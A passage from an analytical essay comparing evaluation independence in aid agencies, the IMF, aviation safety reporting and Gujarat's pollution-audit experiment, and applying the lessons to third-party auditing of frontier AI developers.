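Schmidli and her co-authors then tried to survey American clients. They emailed more than 55,000 addresses and got 62 usable replies, far too few to generalize from. Among those 62, clients dissatisfied with an evaluation more often tried to influence it in possibly harmful ways. Clients with more experience, and those who knew the profession's standards, more often tried to improve the work.

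The distinction between the two kinds of influence is more useful than the percentages. Clients improve a report when they point out factual errors, but make it worse when they insist on a gentler interpretation of the same facts. The World Bank's validators make a similar distinction when they change a rating because of new facts but not because staff restate their case. An AI developer commenting on an external reviewer's draft could follow the same rule, which would be easier to enforce if the reviewer kept a record of the developer's requests.

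### How ratings change what people write

Campbell warned that officials would start to treat an indicator as the goal and neglect the problem behind it. The World Bank's project ratings have had some of this effect, according to *Behind the Mirror*, a 2016 study of self-evaluation across the World Bank Group by its Independent Evaluation Group. The self-evaluation system did well at producing comparable results for the Board, but staff learned little from it. Many saw the completion report as something to get through. They and their managers worried about the rating and about the "disconnect", the Bank's word for the gap between the staff's rating and the evaluators'.

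A team in that position has good reason to include only what helps its case. Suppose the clinic team met its target for births with a midwife, but learned that many mothers stayed away because the midwives were rude. The next team would badly want to know this. But the project's target does not mention rudeness, so the finding cannot raise the rating and might lead the reviewer to ask awkward questions, and the team leaves it out. Everything in the report is true, and the rating may even be right, but the report omits the most useful thing the team learned.

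The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Learning from Evaluation* gives several immediate reasons why staff learn so little from their own evaluations. The evaluations come too late, offer the wrong kind of lesson and sometimes use weak evidence, and assigning and validating ratings distracts people from learning. The group thinks the underlying cause is that the Bank has put accountability ahead of learning.

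Estelle Raimondo, an evaluation researcher who interviewed people inside the Bank, reached a related view in *The power and dysfunctions of evaluation systems in international organizations* (2018). She argued that the system survives partly because it helps the Bank show outsiders that it is accountable, even though it encourages staff to comply with the procedure and protect their ratings. An organisation can therefore sincerely value its thorough evaluation system and still get guarded reports from it.

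This evidence rests heavily on what staff say, and there is no otherwise identical bank without ratings to compare with the World Bank. Ratings also do some good, since staff have a reason not to overclaim when a reviewer can lower their rating. The trouble comes from using one document both to judge the team and to teach its successors. Anthropic's risk reports also serve two purposes, helping the company decide what it may deploy and warning other developers. The staff who draft them know that an awkward detail could affect the deployment decision.

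### Self-censorship at the IMF

People may also hold back when nobody has asked them to. The International Monetary Fund, which monitors the world economy and lends to governments in trouble, gave little warning of the financial crisis that began in 2007. Its Independent Evaluation Office, which answers to the Fund's Executive Board rather than its management, examined why in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011).

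The evaluators put much of the blame on groupthink. Most of the Fund's economists believed that a major crisis in a large rich economy was unlikely, and the departments that might have combined the evidence did not work together closely enough. Some staff also kept doubts to themselves. Senior people told the evaluators that strong dissent could ruin a career, and many staff thought there were limits to how far they could criticise the Fund's largest member governments. The evaluators concluded that self-censorship had been significant even without open political pressure.

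Speaking up did not necessarily help either. In 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, warned at a conference that financial innovation might have made a severe crisis more likely. Nobody stopped him from giving the speech, but the evaluators found that his concerns had little influence on the IMF's main publications.

These interviews call for some caution because they took place after the crisis, when it was more comfortable for economists to say they had kept quiet out of fear than to admit they had seen nothing coming. The two explanations also call for different remedies. Protecting dissenters helps if people are hiding their doubts, but if nearly everyone shares the same mistaken belief, the organisation needs outsiders who do not share it.

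An AI company could have both problems. Its staff may own shares in it, admire their colleagues and believe that the world is better off if their company leads the field. They may therefore soften a draft even if no executive asks them to.

### Making failure cheaper to admit

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

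In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for pilots and others to report near misses. Pilots had reason to be wary of it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA reports of mistakes they have made or seen. NASA's analysts can contact the senders with questions. They then remove identifying details, return the part of each form with the sender's name, and add many of the reports to a public database. If they spot an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it.

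The FAA has agreed not to use the reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. To encourage reporting, it also lets someone who broke a rule by accident avoid a penalty if they can show that they reported it within ten days and they have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it finds out some other way.

People have sent in more than two million reports, so the scheme clearly gets them to describe mistakes that might otherwise have stayed private. Its effect on accidents is much harder to establish. American airlines became far safer over the same decades, but they also got better aircraft, better training, and equipment that warns pilots of high ground and other planes. The number of reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because people choose whether to write, and the promise of a waived penalty encourages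 reports of some kinds of mistake more than others. NASA warns users of the database about this.

AI companies could copy parts of this arrangement. An engineer who accidentally switched off a monitoring system might well report the mistake to an outside body that had no power to punish anyone. Hiding the company's identity would be harder than hiding the engineer's, since only a few companies build the largest models and the details of an incident could reveal which one was involved. The scheme would also do nothing about a risk report whose conclusion is too favourable.

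By contrast, Engineers Without Borders Canada, a development charity, published annual failure reports under its own name from 2008. In them, staff and volunteers described projects and management decisions that had gone wrong and what they had learned. In 2011 the charity launched a website, Admitting Failure, where other organisations could publish accounts of their own failures. It hoped to make it normal for aid workers to discuss failure.

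The reports attracted a good deal of attention, and they show that a charity can publish its mistakes every year and survive. But nobody seems to have measured whether the charity's later projects went better or whether its donors gave more or less, and few other charities published failure reports regularly. In Pritchett's terms, the charity may have been unusually safe, because its core supporters already believed in it and liked its openness. A charity that depends on a sceptical public would be taking a bigger risk by doing the same.

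The charity also chose which failures to publish. An organisation can look good by writing about a mistake it regretted and fixed, and this is far easier than writing about one that is still going on.

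## Are reports more critical when the evaluated team does not commission them?

An organisation that wants franker reports than its staff would volunteer can have someone outside the evaluated team commission them. In many UN bodies, country offices commission some evaluations of their own programmes, and the central evaluation unit commissions others. The evaluators may be outside experts in either case, and the same UN-wide guidelines apply. When a country office commissions the work, the central unit usually only checks its quality from a distance.

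### Counting favourable sentences in UN evaluations

Eckhard and colleagues used this mixture to test whether commissioning affects what evaluators write. They studied 1,082 reports from nine UN bodies, including UNICEF and the World Health Organization, dated from 2012 to 2020. Most evaluations do not end in a grade, so the researchers split the reports into 995,743 sentences and used a language model to classify each one as positive, negative or neutral about the work under evaluation. The model classifies 89 percent of sentences correctly.

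A sentence crediting a project with good partnerships counts as positive, and one complaining that an agency neglected its partners counts as negative. The researchers left out neutral sentences, which cover background or methods. A report's score is the number of positive sentences divided by the total of positive and negative ones.

Executive summaries averaged 55 percent positive when operating units had commissioned the evaluation and 46 percent when central units had. Individual summaries ranged from about 5 percent to 100 percent, so readers can infer very little about who commissioned a report from its score alone.

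An average summary contained about 60 sentences of assessment. A favourable share of 55 percent means 33 favourable sentences and 27 unfavourable ones, while 46 percent means about 28 and 32. The nine-point gap is therefore five or six sentences, enough to shift the majority from unfavourable to favourable.

In the main text the gap was only 4.8 points. Officials and government representatives often told the researchers that policymakers cannot read whole reports, which may run to hundreds of pages. The summaries they read instead are also where the gap is larger. The figures don't show whether operating units' summaries are more positive than the reports behind them or central units' summaries are more critical. Simula made a similar complaint about Anthropic's June system card.

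Counting sentences is a crude way to measure criticism because it counts every sentence equally, so "the training sessions began on time" cancels out "the programme did not reduce child deaths". The language model's mistakes are a smaller problem. If they are random, they make the gap between the two groups of reports look smaller than it is. They could create a false gap only if the model misreads one group more often than the other.

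### Do operating units have easier work to evaluate?

The gap could exist even if nobody softened any findings. A country office may evaluate one vaccination project while the central unit evaluates the organisation's whole health strategy, and single projects tend to succeed more often than whole strategies.

Eckhard and colleagues tried to allow for such differences. When they compared reports only with others from the same organisation and adjusted for the year, the gap stayed at 9.0 points. In a model that accounted for the type of activity and each organisation's size, general performance and independence from its member states, the gap fell to 4.9 points, or about three sentences in a 60-sentence summary.

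It is hard to know how much of that fall is due to easier work, because the researchers changed two things at once. They had only one performance score and one independence score per organisation, so they could no longer limit the comparison to reports from the same organisation. The most useful estimate would keep that limit and also adjust for the type of activity, but their main analysis does not include one.

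Even that estimate could be biased by which projects get evaluated. Central units plan their evaluations in advance, while operating units tend to commission theirs ad hoc or because a donor asks. A country office may evaluate a project it is proud of and skip one that embarrasses it. Its reports would then make its work look better on average than it was, even if each report were honest. The researchers had no separate measure of how well each project had gone, so they could not check for this.

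The sample is also small, at nine organisations. Two of them, the Food and Agriculture Organization and UNESCO, published only centrally commissioned reports, so only seven allow a comparison between the two arrangements. The gap remains when the researchers drop those two. But with so few organisations, the usual methods tend to understate the margin of error, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

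One result in the paper contradicts the paper's own description of it. The researchers expected the most favourable reports where an operating unit commissioned the evaluation and management, rather than the member states, controlled the central evaluation unit. The raw averages fit that expectation. In the regression, however, commissioning by an operating unit adds 7.0 points where member states are in control, and the interaction term for management control is minus 6.2 points. Commissioning by an operating unit therefore adds less than one point where management is in control.

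The researchers write that this result points in the expected direction, but its negative sign means it points the other way. They rejected the hypothesis anyway because the result did not hold up in other versions of the analysis, so the main finding does not depend on it. However, the nine-point gap may not appear in every organisation.

Eckhard and colleagues conclude that evaluators write more favorable reports when operating units commission them, because the evaluators come under pressure or guess what the client wants. This is plausible, since evaluators report pressure from clients in surveys. Such softening probably explains some of the nine-point gap, but the gap may well overstate its effect.

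### A German agency that let managers choose their evaluators

Comparing reports from before and after a rule change within one organisation avoids some of these problems, because the organisation's work is unlikely to become much easier overnight. *What Determines Evaluation Outcomes?* (Michaelowa and Borrmann, 2005) describes such a change at GTZ, then the German government's agency for technical aid. From 2000, GTZ's project managers chose who carried out the progress reviews of their own projects. They tended to pick a colleague who ran another project and might later pick them in return.

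The table shows the percentage of projects that evaluators rated successful at GTZ and at two organisations that did not make this change, the World Bank and KfW, a German state-owned development bank. The World Bank figures come from its evaluation unit's field visits.

| Year | GTZ progress reviews | KfW evaluations | World Bank field evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 74% | 64% | 69% |
| 1995 | 88% | 72% | 63% |
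| 1996 | 89% | 85% | 70% |
| 1997 | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| 1998–99 | 87% | 66% | 76% |
| 2000 | 97% | 73% | 73% |

GTZ's success rate rose by ten points in 2000, the year of the change. Michaelowa and Borrmann think the new rule explains the jump, and they may be right, since the rate had barely moved in the previous five years. But there is only one year of figures after the change, and all three columns contain other jumps at least as large. GTZ's own rate rose by 14 points in 1995, before managers had this power. Crediting the whole rise in 2000 to the new rule risks repeating Governor Ribicoff's mistake about road deaths in Connecticut.

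Evaluations by the German aid ministry give the argument more support. The ministry commissioned its own evaluations of both German agencies' projects, mostly from outside consultants. Its evaluators rated 67 percent of GTZ projects successful, compared with 87 percent in GTZ's own reviews. For KfW the figures were 71 and 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. If the ministry's evaluators were simply harsher, there should have been a similar gap for KfW.

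This evidence also has weaknesses. The ministry's evaluations date from 1990 to 1996 and GTZ's from 1994 to 2000, and they may not have covered the same projects. KfW also had less reason to rate its own work favorably, because foreign aid made up only about 3 percent of its budget. It evaluated projects after they ended, mostly using staff from other departments.

Oddly, GTZ's managers judged their own projects more harshly than the evaluators they had chosen. In their final reports in 2000, managers rated 82 percent of projects successful, compared with 97 percent in the evaluators' progress reviews. Michaelowa and Borrmann suggest that timing explains the difference. A progress review took place while the project was running, when a bad verdict might end both the project and the manager's contract. Managers had much less to lose by the time they wrote the final report.

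A system card is closer to the progress review, because the developer's staff write it while a launch is at stake. If Michaelowa and Borrmann are right about timing, the same staff might give a franker account of the model a year later, once the company has replaced it.

Michaelowa and Borrmann also set out a simple model of the evaluator's choice, in which the evaluator picks λ, the amount by which a report overstates a project's success, to maximise

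U = (1 − θ)A(λ) + θQ(λ) + Z(λ).

Here A is the client's approval, Q is the evaluator's reputation for good work, and Z is how easy the job is. A kinder report makes the job easier because the project manager is more willing to arrange interviews and visits. θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for an evaluator with many other possible employers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering report scores 10 for approval, 4 for reputation and 2 for ease, while an honest one scores 0, 10 and 0. For an evaluator who depends heavily on this client, with θ at 0.2, flattery scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 2 = 10.8 and honesty only 2. For an evaluator with many other options, with θ at 0.9, flattery scores 6.6 and honesty 9. The same person could therefore sensibly write different reports for different clients.

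In this model, an outside consultant is not automatically more independent than an employee. German agencies wanted reports in German, which kept foreign competitors out and left German consultants dependent on a few clients. The head of the World Bank's evaluation unit was a Bank employee, but served a fixed term, renewable only once, and could not take another job at the Bank afterwards. Pleasing project managers would therefore have done little for their career. The unit's other staff did not have the same protection.

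The model also gives a reason to commission evaluations at a senior level. One project's bad rating matters less to a ministry with several hundred projects than to a manager with only one, so the ministry can more easily accept a report that the project failed.

### Two ratings of the same World Bank project

At the World Bank, staff and the evaluation unit rate the same projects, so a difference between their ratings can't be due to one group rating easier projects. *Strategic Evaluations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2025) compared 3,021 pairs of ratings for projects evaluated between 2007 and 2020. The evaluation unit gave nearly 30 percent of the projects a lower rating than staff had, and fewer than 3 percent a higher one. If they had disagreed at random, upgrades and downgrades should have been about equally common.

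For a minority of projects, the unit follows its desk review with a field visit, where evaluators interview officials and the people the project was supposed to help. The field rating replaces the desk rating in the unit's public database, the Independent Evaluation Group's *World Bank Project Ratings*. Qian and colleagues found that 49 percent of field evaluations led to a downgrade, compared with 26 percent of desk reviews.

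Fieldwork probably accounts for part of that difference. A desk reviewer of the rural clinics might read that the Bank's money trained 200 midwives, while a visitor could find out that half of them had moved to the city. But the unit chooses which projects to visit partly by looking for ratings that people might dispute, and those projects were probably more likely to lose marks anyway.

The unit may also downgrade projects that staff rated accurately. One of its lead evaluators told Malik and Stone (2018), in *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending*, that the burden of proof lies with the project team. If the clinics helped but the team never collected the figures to prove it, the unit may still lower the project's rating. But staff might rate themselves even more generously if nobody checked, so the gap could also understate their bias.

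Close agreement between staff and evaluators would be hard to interpret too. Michaelowa and Borrmann point out that it could mean the checks work so well that staff no longer exaggerate, or so badly that evaluators repeat whatever staff tell them. Likewise, if an AI developer's external reviewers always endorsed its risk reports, readers would need to know what evidence the reviewers had gathered themselves.

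Malik and Stone looked for exaggeration within the staff's own reports. Research assistants read 4,206 completion reports from 1994 to 2013 and scored every project objective from 0 to 4. One project, for example, aimed to raise primary school enrolment in Calcutta from 25 to 30 percent and reached 29 percent, which earned a 3. Malik and Stone averaged each project's scores and examined when the staff's overall rating was higher than the average would predict.

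With results held equal, staff rated projects about 0.36 of a point higher on the Bank's six-point scale when a large multinational company had a contract to manage part of the project. These companies did not seem to earn the higher ratings, since their projects achieved slightly less than others.

Malik and Stone think money explains this. The Bank can hold back part of a loan when a project goes badly, but contractors want the borrower to receive the full amount so that they get paid. Project staff also prefer to pay out in full, since full payment counts in the project's favour. A high rating makes the payment easier to justify. The effect appeared for American and Japanese companies, whose governments had the most influence at the Bank, but not for French, German or British ones. Malik and Stone take this as a sign that companies lobbied through their governments.

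The evidence is suggestive at best. Only about 2 percent of the projects in the main analysis, roughly 25 of 1,167, had this kind of management contract, and the results for single countries depend on even fewer. When the researchers included every project with a multinational contractor, the effect on ratings was weaker and no longer statistically significant in their fullest model. They had no direct evidence that any company had lobbied over a rating. Their measure could also miss some exaggeration because it comes from reports that staff wrote themselves, and if staff inflated both the results and the rating, the two would still match.

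Even so, Malik and Stone's argument is a reminder that people outside the team can also want a favorable report. An AI developer's investors and large customers might prefer a reassuring system card, and moving the drafting to another department would not change their preference.

### Whom the evaluation unit depends on

A central evaluation unit is independent of project teams, but somebody still sets its budget, appoints its head and approves its list of evaluations. In some UN bodies the member states make these decisions, in others management does, and in others the two share them.

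Eckhard and colleagues found no clear sign that control by management rather than member states affects how favourable the reports are. Summaries averaged 54 percent positive under management control and 51 percent under member-state control. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the estimated effect changed direction and remained statistically insignificant.

This seems to conflict with earlier work by two of the same researchers. For *Explaining the political use of evaluation in international organizations*, Eckhard and Jankauskas (2020) interviewed evaluators, officials and government representatives at six international organisations. They found striking differences between evaluation units, which tended to favour whoever controlled their budget, staff and agenda.

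The two findings can both be true if the leaning shows up in evaluators' recommendations. The final project report, *Abschlussbericht für DFG Projekt "A 'gold standard' of institutional assessment?"*, describes hand-coding the recommendations in 240 evaluations. Evaluation units controlled by management made vaguer recommendations, often asked for more resources and avoided proposing extra oversight. Units controlled by member states made more specific recommendations, which concentrated on holding the organisation to account.

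Two evaluation units might both find that a food programme reached only half the intended villages. One advises the organisation to strengthen its capacity and seek more funding, while the other advises it to report the number of villages reached to the governing board every quarter. The two reports would score the same on a count of positive and negative findings, although managers would much prefer the first.

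Control over the agenda could matter too, because measuring the reports' tone would not reveal that a unit had never examined the worst programme. Member states may also want good news as much as managers do, at least about programmes they funded or requested.

A simpler explanation is that the later study, with only three organisations in each group, could not detect a moderate effect. Given its standard errors, reports under management's control could be anywhere from about ten points less favourable to four points more favourable than those under member states' control. The study therefore gives little reason to think that control over the budget is harmless.

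The World Bank's evaluation unit reports to the Board, which makes it independent of project managers but may expose it to pressure from governments. Qian and colleagues studied what happened after the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a rival lender led by China, opened in 2016. Its founding members included many of the World Bank's important borrowers, which could now borrow elsewhere. The researchers suspected that the World Bank would try to please these borrowers with better project ratings, which attract less attention than bigger loans or looser conditions.

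Staff ratings for the founders' projects rose after 2016 relative to other countries', but only by about a tenth of a point on the six-point scale, and the statistical evidence was borderline. The evaluation unit did not correct for this by downgrading the founders' projects more often in desk reviews, and in field evaluations it became about 37 percentage points less likely to downgrade them.

There is some reason to doubt an effect that large. It comes from 348 field evaluations spread across 82 countries, and it was much less clear when the researchers counted only downgrades from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. The founders' projects might also have been better, or their staff ratings more accurate, for reasons the researchers did not measure. Of the three World Bank economists they interviewed, two found political influence on ratings plausible, and the third, who had left the Bank,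 knew of no such cases.

One of the economists suggested that, even if no government complains, evaluators may not want colleagues to see them as an obstacle to lending when borrowers can easily go elsewhere. Qian and colleagues also cite work by Christopher Kilby and Katharina Michaelowa, who found that the unit's field ratings were higher for countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Malik and Stone found little sign of such favouritism in the ratings that staff gave, but the evaluation unit may face a different temptation, because the governments whose projects it rates are also represented on the Board it reports to.

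## Does it matter who chooses and pays the outside checker?

The World Bank's evaluators work inside the organisation they check. An AI developer could hire an outside firm instead, but a firm that hopes for repeat business also has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors at some factories but not at others.

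### How Gujarat's factories hired their auditors

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court set up an audit system for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory in the experiment normally had to hire and pay a private firm, which visited three times a year to sample the factory's waste water and boiler smoke. The firm sent its report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could fine a factory or shut it down, so a bad report could be expensive.

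The safeguards meant to keep auditors honest did not seem to be working. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

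With the regulator's help, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a sample of 473 factories, most of them in textiles, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system and kept the rest under the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010.

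Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not refuse. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

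### What changed

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of factories under the old system. They found that 59 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the factories' own auditors had reported only 7 percent. The auditors had also put 73 percent of the factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range. It looks as though many auditors invented a figure that would pass without attracting attention.

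Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85 percent of readings as within the limits, compared with 56 percent in the colleges' measurements. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm's readings under the two systems, those from factories under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

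Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, but almost entirely at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator rarely used its harshest penalties on factories slightly over a limit, but used them more than 70 percent of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where someone was likely to act on them. The average drop in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

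The reform did not reduce the number of missing reports. About three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year under either system, and the researchers suspect that the dirtiest factories were especially likely to skip filing under the old one.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. They have limited evidence on two of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began, but all the auditors in the new system got that incentive at the same time, so there is no proper comparison group. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after the colleges rechecked one of their clients. Nobody has comparable evidence for random assignment or the central fund alone. A government that copied only one part of the reform could not count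 on an 80 percent fall.

### A simple model of the auditor's choice

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform support each other. An illustration with invented numbers shows how that could work. Suppose an auditor finds that a factory is over the limit and cares only about money. The auditor will shade the report if

F > p × L,

where F is the future income the auditor keeps by pleasing the client, p is the chance of getting caught and L is the loss if that happens.

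Under the old system, a pleased factory might hire the auditor for two more years at 24,000 rupees a year, so the repeat work (F) is worth 48,000 rupees. If an auditor who slants the report has a 1 percent chance of getting caught and would then lose 300,000 rupees of future work, the expected loss is only 3,000 rupees, so the auditor can expect to make money by slanting it.

With random assignment, the factory can no longer offer repeat business, but it could still offer a bribe, say of 20,000 rupees. Repeat measurements raise the chance of getting caught. If the colleges recheck one reading in five, and a recheck exposes a false reading only half the time because pollution varies from day to day, that chance rises to 10 percent and the expected loss to 30,000 rupees, which is more than the bribe.

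| Arrangement | Gain from shading (F) | Expected loss (p × L) | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 48,000 | 3,000 | Shades the report |
| Random assignment only | 20,000 | 3,000 | Shades the report |
| Repeat measurements only | 48,000 | 30,000 | Shades the report |
| Both | 20,000 | 30,000 | Reports honestly |

One change might be enough with other numbers, and the experiment does not show which numbers are realistic. The model also leaves out the cost of doing the audit. An auditor who is paid 24,000 rupees loses money on a proper audit that costs 40,000, even if the factory would accept an honest report. The central fund therefore had to pay more than the market price.

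### Who picks and pays AI evaluators

AI developers choose their outside evaluators much as Gujarat's factories did, except that using one is still largely voluntary. Three US states have laid the groundwork for compulsory audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The developer and the evaluator negotiate a private contract that covers what the evaluator may see and publish and how long the tests last. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and sometimes get only days. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them.

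Evaluators generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, who do not say which evaluators are paid by developers. Because the contracts are usually confidential, readers of a system card often cannot tell whether the developer paid the outside tester mentioned in it.

METR is more open about its funding than most outside evaluators. It takes no money from AI companies, but they give it free model access, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It turns down donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

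Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies, in January 2026. It accepts free model use from leading developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Unlike METR, it takes money from the companies' employees, who contributed to the $7.5 million it had raised by its launch, The Decoder reported. Brundage says these donors want more accountability. That may well be true, but some may also own shares in the companies, and METR's rule avoids having to guess which motive is stronger.

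Government institutes are publicly funded. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, so it does not need a developer's money, but it still needs the developer's permission to test a model before release.

An evaluator that takes no fees can therefore still face the auditor's choice in the model above. Here F is early access to the developer's next AI model, which the developer can withhold after a harsh report. The chance of getting caught is small because few others have the access needed to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid damaging findings. Evaluators can clearly resist that pressure, since METR publicly criticised the reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report and Anthropic still gave it access to the August report. METR also has a lot to lose if people stop believing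 it is independent, so its L may be large.

### What developers offer and what reformers want

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that outsiders can check a developer's own tests and reasoning, try different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The last is closer to consulting than to checking, but a company could call all three third-party assessment.

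The Frontier Model Forum leaves the important choices to the developer. It says developers "may engage" assessors at the times and depths most likely to be useful, and should give them only the minimum information necessary. The assessors are meant to complement the company's internal work rather than replace it. The Forum leaves the question of how to fund them for later.

There are reasons for this caution. In 2025, few organisations could do the work rigorously and securely, and they had no agreed technical standards to follow. An assessor who leaked a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could do serious harm. But none of this explains why the company under review should pick the reviewer.

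Brundage and colleagues propose that outsiders audit the whole company, with access comparable to that of its trusted engineers. They think in-house auditors alone are not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance, whereas the Frontier Model Forum accepts that a company's own staff could do some of the open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent. Several of the 48 contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and these organisations would gain work and influence if companies adopted it.

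The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far to trust an auditor who reports finding no problems. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could catch | What could still get past | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks of testing the model, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
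| AAL-2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results, careless safety work | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and decisions | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including of the hardware, that assume the company may be lying | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Unknown methods of evasion, compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

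An AAL-1 audit has much the same weakness as the World Bank's desk reviews, because the auditor relies heavily on what the organisation chooses to show. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests and look through its records, making it harder for a developer to publish seven good results and leave out three bad ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

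### Rules for auditors, and someone to check them

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit and make people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They would also require audit firms to keep auditing separate from consulting. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it before an accounting scandal brought Enron down.

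They also want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any one client. In other industries, the warning threshold is often 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. This threshold would be hard to apply to a firm that audits only leading AI developers, because there are few of them. If the firm had five equal clients, each would supply 20 percent of its fees.

These rules resemble the safeguards that Gujarat already had on paper, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the rules would not be enough while auditors still hope for more work from the same companies. Insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, could pay the auditors instead. The money could also come from a fund run by a regulator, which would be closest to the Gujarat reform, or from an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues do not choose among these options because there is little evidence about how well they work,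 but they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

It also calls for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. An AI version would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. One way to inspect an audit is to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion, roughly as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The American board is only a partly encouraging precedent, because its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically and neglecting detail.

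Repeating an AI audit would also be harder than repeating a pollution reading. A second evaluator can rerun a test of whether a model helps with hacking, but two honest evaluators may disagree about whether the overall risk is "low". Many Gujarat auditors apparently made up their numbers, whereas AI developers are usually accused of describing accurate numbers too favorably. The experiment did not measure whether auditors describe results more frankly when they are paid independently.

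Random assignment also has practical problems. Only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of leading AI models, and many specialise in one risk, such as biology or deception. A new evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need that time, so a regulator could assign an evaluator for several years without letting the company choose who it is.

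### Audits since the proposal

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has since done similar reviews of parts of Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports. AVERI plans pilot audits, but in *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a research institute that does not aim to be the auditor itself.

Developers are now paying for more outside scrutiny. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators by the autumn. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

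A month earlier, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had argued that the White House deal contained a giant loophole, and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments of AI systems, so it could profit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is still a good one. If the companies choose and pay their auditors in the usual way, they will recreate the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Even then, the White House could have a second evaluator repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests. The rechecks at Gujarat's old-system factories offer some tentative support for this, since those auditors became more accurate even though the factories still paid them.

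## What happens after an evaluator reports failure?

In Gujarat, honest pollution readings changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Aid evaluators cannot punish anyone, so they depend even more on what managers do with a bad report. The World Bank and the British government require managers to respond to such reports in writing, and both publish the responses. But managers can accept a recommendation and still change very little.

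### From recommendation to action at the World Bank

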